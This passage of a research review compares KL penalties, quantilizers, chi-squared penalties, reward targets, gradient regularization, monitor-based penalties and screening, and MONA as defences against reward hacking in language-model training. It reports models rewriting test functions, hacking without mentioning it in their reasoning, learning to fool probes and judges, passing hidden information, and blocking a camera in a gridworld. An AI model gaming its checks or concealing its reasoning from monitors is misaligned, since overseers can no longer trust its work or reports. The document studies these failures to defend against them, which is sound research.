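When Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful answers, a KL penalty towards the original model prevented most of the wider misalignment. Developers more often use this penalty in reinforcement learning, to guard against reward hacking. A reward model is usually trained on comparisons between the reference model's answers, so its scores are most reliable for similar answers. A policy that stays close to the reference model should therefore mostly produce answers that the reward model scores correctly.

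The KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, whether or not the change was harmful. Keeping the policy close to a reference model can therefore allow a tiny change that exploits the reward while preventing a large one needed to learn a useful skill.

### The penalty and its optimum

With a proxy reward r, a reference model π₀ and a penalty weight β, the objective is:

maximize E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀)

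Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the best policy, which sets the probability of each answer x by the same formula as in the delivery example:

π(x) = π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Korbak and his coauthors interpret it as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward were perfect. So the penalty also keeps a model's writing fluent and varied, which is a separate benefit from preventing reward hacking.

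The formula shows how much protection the penalty gives. Suppose the reference model produces a certain exploit once in a million answers, all other answers score the same, and β = 1. If the exploit scores 5 points more than the other answers, the best policy uses it about once in 7,000 answers. At 10 points more, it uses the exploit in 2 percent of answers, and at 20 points more, in 99.8 percent. An answer with a probability of exactly zero under the reference model would stay at zero whatever its reward, but language models give almost every text some probability.

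### Limits on each update

A trust region also uses the KL divergence, but it compares each new policy with the one just before it. The divergence from the starting model can be much larger than the sum of the divergences from each update, because the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. If 100 updates go in the same direction, each with a divergence of 0.0001, the final policy has a divergence of about 1 from the starting model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models with PPO, a standard algorithm that discourages large changes in a single update. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the divergence from it rose roughly with the square of the number of steps.

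Limits on each update mainly keep training stable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a baseline trained from scratch, with no reference model, that had a KL penalty towards the policy that generated the latest batch of data. Although this penalty was a term in the objective, it limited each update, as a trust region does. When the researchers removed it on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, the error rose during training instead of falling.

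### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao and his coauthors measured how far a policy can pursue a proxy reward before it does harm. Human judgments are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models to maximize the proxies' scores. The true reward rose at first and later fell, a pattern they call overoptimization. It followed this curve:

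true reward = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π‖π₀)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. If a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the true reward peaks at about 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20, and falls back to zero when the divergence reaches about 148. Proxies trained on more data gave higher true rewards and less overoptimization.

The researchers then varied the weight of the KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had a higher proxy score but no higher true reward. The penalty therefore had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early. The researchers cautioned that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

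PPO's limit on each update also slowed the drift from the starting model and seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did. Gao's group could not explain why. This favours putting the constraint in the update rule rather than in the objective, but the comparison was not controlled, because every reinforcement learning run used PPO.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tests best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy reward is used. This method's KL divergence from the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence for the same improvement, so a given KL limit can restrict one method much more than another.

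*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for the true reward. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### Practice in 2026

Developers now disagree about whether to use the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent work has generally removed it for tasks a program can check, such as mathematics, so that models can move further from where they started. The paper lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo as models trained without the penalty, while the developers of Kimi kept it for stability.

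Saving memory is another reason to drop the penalty, because the reference model has to stay loaded during training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without the penalty because the two available graphics processors could not hold both models. Other researchers still include it by default. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), for example, uses a weight of 0.04 with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

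Dropping the penalty is safer when a program checks the answers than when a reward model scores them, because a correct check leaves less to exploit. But the checking program can have flaws too.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward occasionally has huge errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

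Suppose the proxy's error exceeds x with probability x⁻², for any x above 1. Under the reference model, the error then exceeds one million with probability 10⁻¹². Now suppose a policy behaves like the reference model 99.9 percent of the time and produces one of these extreme answers the rest of the time. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about

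0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log 0.999 ≈ 0.02

The true quality of its answers has hardly changed, because 99.9 percent of them are the same as before. The exploit requires even less divergence when the answers are more extreme. With errors above one billion, the policy has to give such answers only once in a million to gain 1,000, and the divergence falls to about 0.00003.

This is possible because the distribution of errors has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. With a light tail, the same exploit requires a large KL divergence. For example, if the error exceeded x with probability e⁻ˣ, moving a probability of 0.001 to errors above one million would require a KL divergence of about 1,000. The formula for the best policy is also undefined under a heavy tail, because Z is infinite at every β.

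Kwa and his coauthors then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two open models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were roughly normally distributed, which implies a light tail. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret but consistent with a light tail. The researchers also searched for token sequences that would get extreme scores. Using the best one they found in 1 percent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

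These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart wasn't a danger for those two models, but they don't prove that the penalty is enough. The guarantee of good outcomes under light-tailed errors holds only if the errors are independent of true quality, which Kwa's group thinks is probably false in practice. They also expect that future rewards could have heavy-tailed errors. However, their theorem shows only that bad policies with high scores exist. Training may not find them, because it can reinforce an extreme answer only after the model produces one.

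Limiting the range of the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart in this form. A program that scores each answer 0 or 1 can be wrong by at most 1 on any answer. But a policy can still learn to get a 1 by cheating, and if it does so on half its answers, limiting the range hasn't helped much.

### A reference model that is unsure

A reference model may also give too much probability to actions that people would never take. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a language model trained to predict human text only approximates the people who wrote it. In an unfamiliar situation, it can't rule out many such actions, so it gives them some probability, which reinforcement learning can then increase.

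Staying close to the reference model doesn't guarantee staying close to human behavior. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the reference model takes it 0.5 percent of the time, and the trained policy behaves identically to the reference model. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then zero, but its KL divergence from human behavior is infinite.

Cohen's group proves a stronger result for an idealized reference model that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. One such hypothesis is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event, and then do whatever earns the most reward. All the data so far fit this hypothesis as well as they fit normal behaviour. If describing the switch takes 100 extra bits, the hypothesis has at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the normal one. A policy that follows it after the event then has a total KL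 divergence of at most about 100 bits, however long it runs.

More training data barely help, because the bound depends on how simply someone could describe an event that hasn't happened yet, not on the amount of data. Simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with a KL penalty towards Mixtral, an open model, and found that it exploited the fact that Mixtral rarely gives simple behaviour a very low probability. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that today's systems are too weak to fail exactly as the theory predicts.

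They suggest a reference model that asks for help when it is unsure, but nobody yet has a practical way to build the version they analyse. They don't recommend switching to a cruder measure of distance such as total variation, which measures how much probability has moved, because a limit of 0.01 would let a policy do anything 1 percent of the time.

### Limiting how much likelier any answer can become

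A quantilizer stays close to the reference policy in a stricter sense. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks possible actions by proxy reward and samples from the top 10 percent in proportion to how often the reference policy would take each one. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

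In the heavy-tailed example, the probability of an answer with an error above one million can rise only from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹. The cap also limits harm that nobody has measured. If every action's harm is zero or more, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times the reference policy's. This guarantee needs no assumption about tails. Taylor proved that no other strategy gives a better guarantee of this kind.

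The guarantee still depends on the reference policy, because multiplying the risk of disaster by ten may be acceptable when that risk is very small, but not when it is 5 percent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple, and asks how developers would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk.

The cap also has to cover whole plans, because an agent that quantilizes each of six decisions separately can make a harmful sequence of six actions a million times as likely. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

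Quantilization limits performance. If a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer can solve it at most once in 1,000, while ordinary reinforcement learning might bring the success rate close to 100 percent. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned its proxy reward for leaning forward, so an ordinary agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers imitated only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards.

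Quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tasks, but on two of them they did somewhat worse than imitating every demonstration. The one clear gain over imitation was on the hopping task, by a 0.01-quantilizer that learned from only about 38 of the 3,835 demonstrations. Carey also shows that the guarantee disappears if the proxy can underestimate good behaviour without limit.

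Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap, since it can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is under the reference model. Gao's group still saw overoptimization with this method. The cap limits how far the true reward can fall but doesn't prevent it from falling.

### A penalty that notices rare extremes

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) keeps the penalty but replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, the average of π(x)/π₀(x) − 1 over the policy's own answers. The chi-squared divergence grows in proportion to the probability ratio, while the KL divergence grows only with the ratio's logarithm. The table applies both measures to two policies from the heavy-tailed example.

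| | Extreme answers 0.1% of the time | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the proxy's favour (2 under the reference model) | about 2,000 | 6.3 |
| Largest increase in any answer's probability | a billion times | 10 times |
| KL divergence | 0.02 | 2.3 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1,000,000 | 9 |

A KL limit loose enough to allow the quantilizer would also allow the exploit, whose KL divergence is less than a hundredth of the quantilizer's. A chi-squared limit of 10 would allow the quantilizer but block the exploit.

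Laidlaw's group also measures closeness by comparing how often the policy and the reference visit each state and take each action there, instead of comparing only their choices in each state. In one of their simulations, an agent gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less each time is a small change in the agent's choices, but it eventually takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

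They define a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when maximizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. If the correlation is ρ, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²))

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' frequencies, and each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. The theorem needs the proxy's standard deviation to be finite, which it isn't in the heavy-tailed example.

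They tested the penalties in five settings. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
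| Chi-squared penalty on frequencies | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

The KL penalty prevented the worst reward hacking everywhere but gave almost no improvement over the reference policy on the pandemic and insulin tasks. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, penalizing actions is the same as penalizing frequencies, so the penalties differ only in their choice of divergence, which made little difference. The distinction between actions and frequencies will matter more for language models that act over many steps. These results use the best weight for each penalty, which developers would have trouble finding if they couldn't measure the true reward.

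### Limits on the proxy rewards

Developers can limit how high the policy pushes each proxy reward instead of how far it moves from the reference model. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One proxy measured how closely the model's reply matched a human reply in wording, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other measures of text quality as the true reward.

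The true reward rose with each proxy's score up to a certain value, called the proxy point, and then fell. Optimizing both proxies together shifted their proxy points, so the points had to be estimated jointly. The most successful method made closeness to the reference model the objective and required each proxy's score to equal its proxy point. A Lagrange multiplier enforced each target and could turn negative to lower a score that had risen above it.

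This method beat training with fixed weights, even though both approaches had ten preliminary runs to choose settings. It also stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10 percent too high or too low gave worse results. A variant searched for the targets within a single run, but every version needed some access to the true reward. If that reward comes from human judgments, developers have to keep paying for them.

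The targets apply to average scores, so they don't fix the problem of extreme errors. If a proxy had a heavy tail, the policy closest to the reference model could reach its target by giving a few answers with enormous scores. That couldn't happen in this experiment, because both scores had an upper limit.

### Steering away from sharp peaks

Ackermann's group starts from the idea that exploits are fragile. A judge model may give full marks to a wrong answer with a particular arrangement of brackets, but a slightly different arrangement loses them. An exploit is therefore often a sharp peak in the proxy reward, while good answers tend to form a broad, flat one. Their method, gradient regularization, subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the gradient from the average proxy reward J:

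maximize J − γ‖∇J‖²

Unlike the other penalties, gradient regularization in effect changes the update rule, although it is written as part of the objective. The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, so the penalty is zero there and the highest peak is still the best solution. But the penalty affects which peak training reaches. The algorithm calculates the gradient at the current parameters and again slightly further uphill, then subtracts a multiple of the difference from the update. Suppose the slope is 2 now and the multiple is one half. If the slope ahead is 3, the update uses 1.5, and if the slope ahead is 1, it uses 2.5. Training therefore slows down where the slope gets steeper and speeds up where it levels off.

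The same researchers found other evidence that the path training takes affects the result. They used a KL penalty to train models to summarize online posts, and replaced the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, five rounds at one penalty weight have the same optimal policy as a single run at a fifth of that weight, but no single weight they tried matched the results of the resets. With resets, a 1-billion-parameter model beat the human-written summaries 78 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent with an ordinary KL penalty. Resets made almost no difference for one of the other three models they tested, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

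The next table compares gradient regularization with a KL penalty. The first row shows the share of answers a judge preferred to a reference answer, and the other rows show accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Task and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
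| Mathematics, rule-based check, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, AI judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, AI judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

In the last row, the model trained without a penalty became far worse at mathematics. The KL penalty prevented this, but it reduced the smaller model's accuracy when the reward came from a rule-based check. Gradient regularization did best in every row. It also needs no reference model, and in one experiment it added 0.09 seconds to a training step in which generating answers took 7.4 seconds.

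The models were small, and the theory has gaps. It assumes actions that vary continuously, while language models choose between separate words. It also doesn't cover exploits that form flat peaks. If a judge preferred every long answer to every short one, small changes to a long answer wouldn't lower its score, and gradient regularization could even steer the policy towards long answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge the general risk but didn't observe it.

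### Penalizing change in only some contexts

A KL penalty on every answer penalizes useful changes as much as harmful ones. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tests a narrower penalty on programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader called a testing function that the model could define itself, so it could pass by writing a test that checked nothing. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters under a system prompt that cast it as a programmer. They penalized divergence from the original model only when there was no system prompt. The results below were measured with the programmer prompt.

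| Training | Problems solved | Answers that exploited the grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| KL penalty on training answers | 40.7% | 0% |
| KL penalty without the system prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty stopped the exploit but lost most of the improvement in accuracy. The narrower one kept most of it, though the differences in accuracy are small compared with the variation between runs. Surprisingly, a penalty applied under one prompt stopped the exploit under another. The researchers explain that the penalty makes the exploit less likely in every context, so training rarely samples it and rarely reinforces it. The same penalty didn't stop the behaviour when they trained the model on written examples of exploiting the grader, because those examples supplied the exploit directly.

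*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) applies a KL penalty to the prompt but not to the answers. A language model predicts each word of a prompt from the words before it, and the penalty keeps these predictions close to the reference model's. On three tasks, this kept the rate of reward hacking below 3 percent, compared with up to 100 percent in ordinary training, and accuracy was at least as good.

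The researchers then found that copying the internal activations for a prompt from one model to another could transfer or reduce reward hacking. When a model starts to exploit a reward, it therefore seems to learn, in part, a different representation of the task. But the penalty applies only to that representation, so it would not penalize a policy that found and used an exploit while still representing its prompts in the same way.

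## Whether to penalize detected reward hacking or drop it from training

Developers who can recognize reward hacking have a more direct option than a KL penalty. They can run a monitor over a model's answers during training. As with the delivery agent's flagged trips, they can either penalize the flagged answers or screen them, which means dropping them from the update. The model, tasks and monitor can stay the same in both cases, so this compares the objective and optimizer families unusually directly.

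### What each choice does to a batch

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a programming problem. Two are correct, two are hacks that pass the grader's tests without solving the problem, and four are wrong and fail the tests. Each answer that passes gets a reward of 3.5, and each answer that fails gets 0.5. GRPO computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the answer's probability. Here the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so correct answers and hacks both have an advantage of 1.

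The table shows how the advantages change if a perfect monitor flags both hacks. The last column gives the effect on the log-probability of hacking, in arbitrary units, for a simple policy with one parameter per kind of answer.

| Treatment of flagged answers | Correct | Hack | Wrong | Effect on hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | −1 | +3.0 |
| Screening | 1.41 | none | −0.71 | +0.7 |
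| Penalty of 3 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.6 |
| Penalty of 6 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | −2.8 |

Screening removes hacks from the calculation, but hacking still becomes slightly more likely because the update takes probability away from wrong answers and some of it goes to hacks. A penalty of 3 makes a detected hack exactly as bad as a wrong answer, so training discourages both. A penalty of 6 discourages hacks more strongly but no longer discourages wrong answers.

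If the monitor misses one of the two hacks, screening leaves the missed hack with an advantage of 1.15 and nothing to offset it. Under a penalty of 3, the missed hack has an advantage of 1.29 but the detected one has −0.77, so together they encourage hacking less than half as strongly. But penalties do more damage when the monitor flags a good answer by mistake, because training then discourages good work, whereas screening only discards the answer.

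### Perfect labels and weak monitors

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared penalizing detected reward hacking with dropping it from training on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In their main task, the model solved programming problems but could also pass by replacing the function that ran the tests. It almost never did this before training. Every run included a weak KL penalty. In all ten runs without a monitor, the model learned the hack.

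The researchers had published a smaller version of the experiment in December 2025, with three runs per treatment. The model trained without a monitor hacked on about 79 percent of test problems. When the monitor used perfect labels, the rate was about 0 percent with penalties and 0.9 percent with screening. With less accurate monitors, hacking rose above 20 percent in four screening runs but only one penalty run. Screening did less harm to programming performance, which was 2.3 percentage points higher than with penalties when the monitors were equally accurate.

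Screening had another weakness in that version. In one run, the monitor flagged more than half of the answers, so the few hacks it missed made up a larger share of the answers that remained.

The later version used ten runs for each treatment and trained for twice as long. Even with perfect labels, the model learned to hack in four of the ten screening runs. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the test function and failed the real tests. Some answers replaced the function but also solved the problem, so screening left them in with full reward and training reinforced replacing the function. The effectiveness of screening therefore depends on how a hack is defined, because screening does not discourage behaviour that falls just outside the definition.

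### Monitors that the model can learn to pass

Developers rarely have perfect labels, so Wong and colleagues tested two realistic kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other was a judge, a larger language model that reads the answer. With a simple penalty based on either monitor, most runs still ended in hacking, and programming ability stayed close to its starting level. In some runs, the model had learned to pass the monitor.

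A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Simulated monitors, made by randomly flipping perfect labels until only 90 or 70 percent were correct, did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for a model to learn.

Even random monitor errors leave some incentive to hack. With a 90 percent accurate monitor and a penalty of 3, a hack earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. A model that honestly solves 35 percent of its problems earns about 1.25, after allowing for false alarms. Honest attempts earn more than hacking only if the model solves more than 20 percent of the problems, which is roughly the share Qwen3-4B could solve before training.

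This helps explain why easier problems reduced hacking. On a set where the model could already solve about half the problems, it learned to hack in 60 percent of unmonitored runs, compared with all of them on harder problems.

Stronger judges also helped. Four judges performed similarly before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy as training went on. The model solved 19.4 percent of problems after training with the strongest judge, compared with 12.7 percent with the standard judge.

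### Signal strength and evasion

A weak penalty may not deter reward hacking, while a strong one can make training mainly reward passing the monitor. Wong and colleagues varied the penalty's strength by changing its weight, the monitor's sensitivity, and whether the penalty was fixed or rose with the monitor's score. They treated screening as the weakest signal because dropped answers receive no penalty.

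Stronger penalties reduced hacking. Light or infrequent penalties did not stop it, and the model learned the hack without having to evade the monitor. When the monitor was a probe, however, stronger penalties also led the model to change its internal representations. The researchers measured this by running the same answers through the original and trained models and comparing the probe's scores, which were often lower for the trained models.

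The strongest setting was a graded penalty weighted at twice the reward for a correct answer. In 40 percent of those runs the model degenerated, meaning it gave almost no correct answers and had largely stopped attempting the problems. A graded penalty lowers the reward for nearly every answer, and at that weight the average penalty was close to the full reward for a correct answer. Degeneration was rare elsewhere, and the whole study had 12 cases in 670 runs.

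Dropping answers flagged by a probe did not change the model's representations, probably because it removes those answers from the comparison that drives training. Under a penalty, an answer that passes the probe scores higher than a similar one that doesn't, so training favours whatever distinguishes them. Some runs that dropped flagged answers still learned hacks that the probe couldn't recognize from the start. When judges were used instead of a probe, dropping flagged answers had no advantage over penalizing them.

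A penalty can also weaken a probe without any sign in the model's answers. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never learned to hack, so developers who looked only at its answers would have called the run a success. But the share of known hacks that the probe could detect had fallen from 89 to 48 percent, so it would have missed about half of any hacks the model learned later.

Checking the result with a different monitor may not help either. In three runs that used a judge in training, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent.

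The researchers then applied these lessons to two other tasks. In one, a medical chatbot received half credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. In the other, a model wrote short biographies under a reward that gave extra weight to the number of facts, so it learned to invent them. The improved versions used more sensitive monitors, easier problems, and either screening by a probe or penalties from a stronger judge.

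Both methods reduced the chatbot's false agreement to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Screening with the probe lowered medical accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, while the judge's penalties did not lower it. On the biographies, the judge's penalties stopped the hack, but screening with the probe reduced it by only 9 percentage points. The probe used there detected only about 30 percent of the hacks that emerged.

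So for this one small model, the better place for the constraint depended on the monitor. Wong and colleagues recommend screening with probes but not with judges, and found that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

### Making the penalty depend on the reward

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tried a different penalty on a similar programming task. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, one describing taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other describing doing the job properly. They averaged the difference in the model's activations across the pairs to get a direction that represents shortcuts. During training, they scored each answer by how far the model's activations pointed in that direction.

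Their method, advantage modification, lowers the reward of answers with above-average scores before GRPO calculates advantages. Let r be the reward, z the number of standard deviations by which the shortcut score exceeds the group's average, and α the strength of the penalty. For answers with z above zero, the two versions are:

- Additive: r − αz
- Multiplicative: r × (1 − α/(1 + e^(−z)))

Suppose α = 2, and a hack that earned 3.5 has z = 1. The additive version reduces its reward to 1.5, still more than the 0.5 that an honest wrong answer earns. The multiplicative version reduces it to −1.6, so hacking earns less than an honest wrong answer. It also subtracts less from answers that earned little. With α = 1, the multiplicative version would leave the hack with 0.94, still more than the honest wrong answer. That fits Wu and Tang's finding that raising α from 1 to 2 cut one model's hacking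 rate from 84 to 25 percent.

The table shows how often two small models hacked when they had the opportunity, and how many problems they solved when they didn't.

| Treatment in training | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacked | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
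| Multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole in training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Advantage modification is a penalty despite its name, and belongs in the objective family. Its two versions differ more from each other than the better one does from an ordinary judge penalty, so the form of a penalty can matter a lot.

Wu and Tang also found that the shortcut direction was nearly the same whether they trained the model with or without the loophole. But they checked this on models trained without their penalty. Given what happened to the probes in Wong's experiments, it matters more whether the direction still detects hacks after training has penalized it.

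### Penalties on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can provide valuable warnings of misbehavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one OpenAI model to read the reasoning of another as it worked on programming tasks. This could catch reward hacking far more effectively than monitoring actions and outputs alone, even though the monitor was the weaker model.

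A model penalized for reasoning about a hack can avoid the penalty by hacking without mentioning it, because the penalty applies to what the model writes. Wong and colleagues cite Baker's work as evidence that such penalties can fail to stop the hacking while making the reasoning less informative.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. They give this as a reason Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

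*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Solutions with signs of reward hacking became 26 percent more common over the run. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 hacks at the start, including 11 silent ones, there were 126 at the end, including 46 silent ones. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model discussed hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports the view that the penalty caused the silence, though the evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model.

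Penalties don't always teach concealment. The medical chatbot actually stopped agreeing with mistaken diagnoses when a judge penalized it. The reference text supported 11 percent of the claims in the biographies with no monitor, 32 percent with the improved judge, and 49 percent when the model was trained without the loophole. Wong and colleagues also cite experiments by Mohammad Taufeeque's group in which penalties made some models honest and others evasive.

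There is also evidence that a successful penalty can prevent wider harm. When researchers trained a model on real coding environments, learning to hack made it behave worse on a range of unrelated safety tests. When they repeated the training with a penalty for hacking, its scores on those tests did not get worse.

The difference seems to depend on whether honest work is the easiest way to avoid the penalty. Penalizing false claims in an answer can favour true ones, but if the penalty falls on a sentence that admits to a hack, the model can avoid it by leaving the sentence out and still earn the same reward for the hack. Keeping the penalty away from the reasoning does not fully solve the problem. Wong and colleagues point to research suggesting that training only on a model's outputs can also make its reasoning less revealing.

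### Never rewarding the preparation for a hack

Penalties and screening both require a monitor that can recognize the hack. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that works without one. It applies to hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the early action because it credits that action with the later reward.

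Suppose the delivery agent receives a penalty of 5 whenever the sensor at the school gate records it, and that it can cover the sensor before setting off, which lowers its total by 0.1. While the sensor works, the agent's best option is the slow route, worth 6. If the agent covers the sensor, the fast route is worth 10, for a total of 9.9. Ordinary training therefore makes the agent more likely to cover the sensor.

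Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) trains each action only on its own immediate reward plus an approval score. An overseer sets that score by predicting how useful the action will be later. If the overseer sees no use in covering the sensor and gives that action no approval, covering the sensor is worth −0.1, while leaving it alone is worth 0. Training then discourages covering the sensor even if nobody realizes what doing so would achieve.

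MONA changes both the optimizer and the objective. It blocks later rewards from affecting earlier actions, and it adds approval so that the agent can still learn useful plans. Like the algorithms that ignore a supervisor's interventions, it leaves something out of the learning signal. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, for example by making the action look better than it is.

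They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, and gave both methods exactly the same rewards.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A judge rewarded tests for being valid, but not for thoroughness. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and then code that passed them without solving the task. It got a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but the MONA model did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

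In the second, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

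The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment in this case. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still passed the information on covertly. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third setting was a grid in which an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a block go in, but the agent could obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push both into the hole. Agents that learned from rewards many steps ahead did this, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the approval scores less accurate, an agent that looked only one step ahead often failed at the task. An agent with a somewhat longer horizon could still perform well without the hack, even when the scores were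 very inaccurate.

The approval must not depend on what happens next. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the judge's approval with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job. The hack returned because the model learned to pass information about nationality to the copy.

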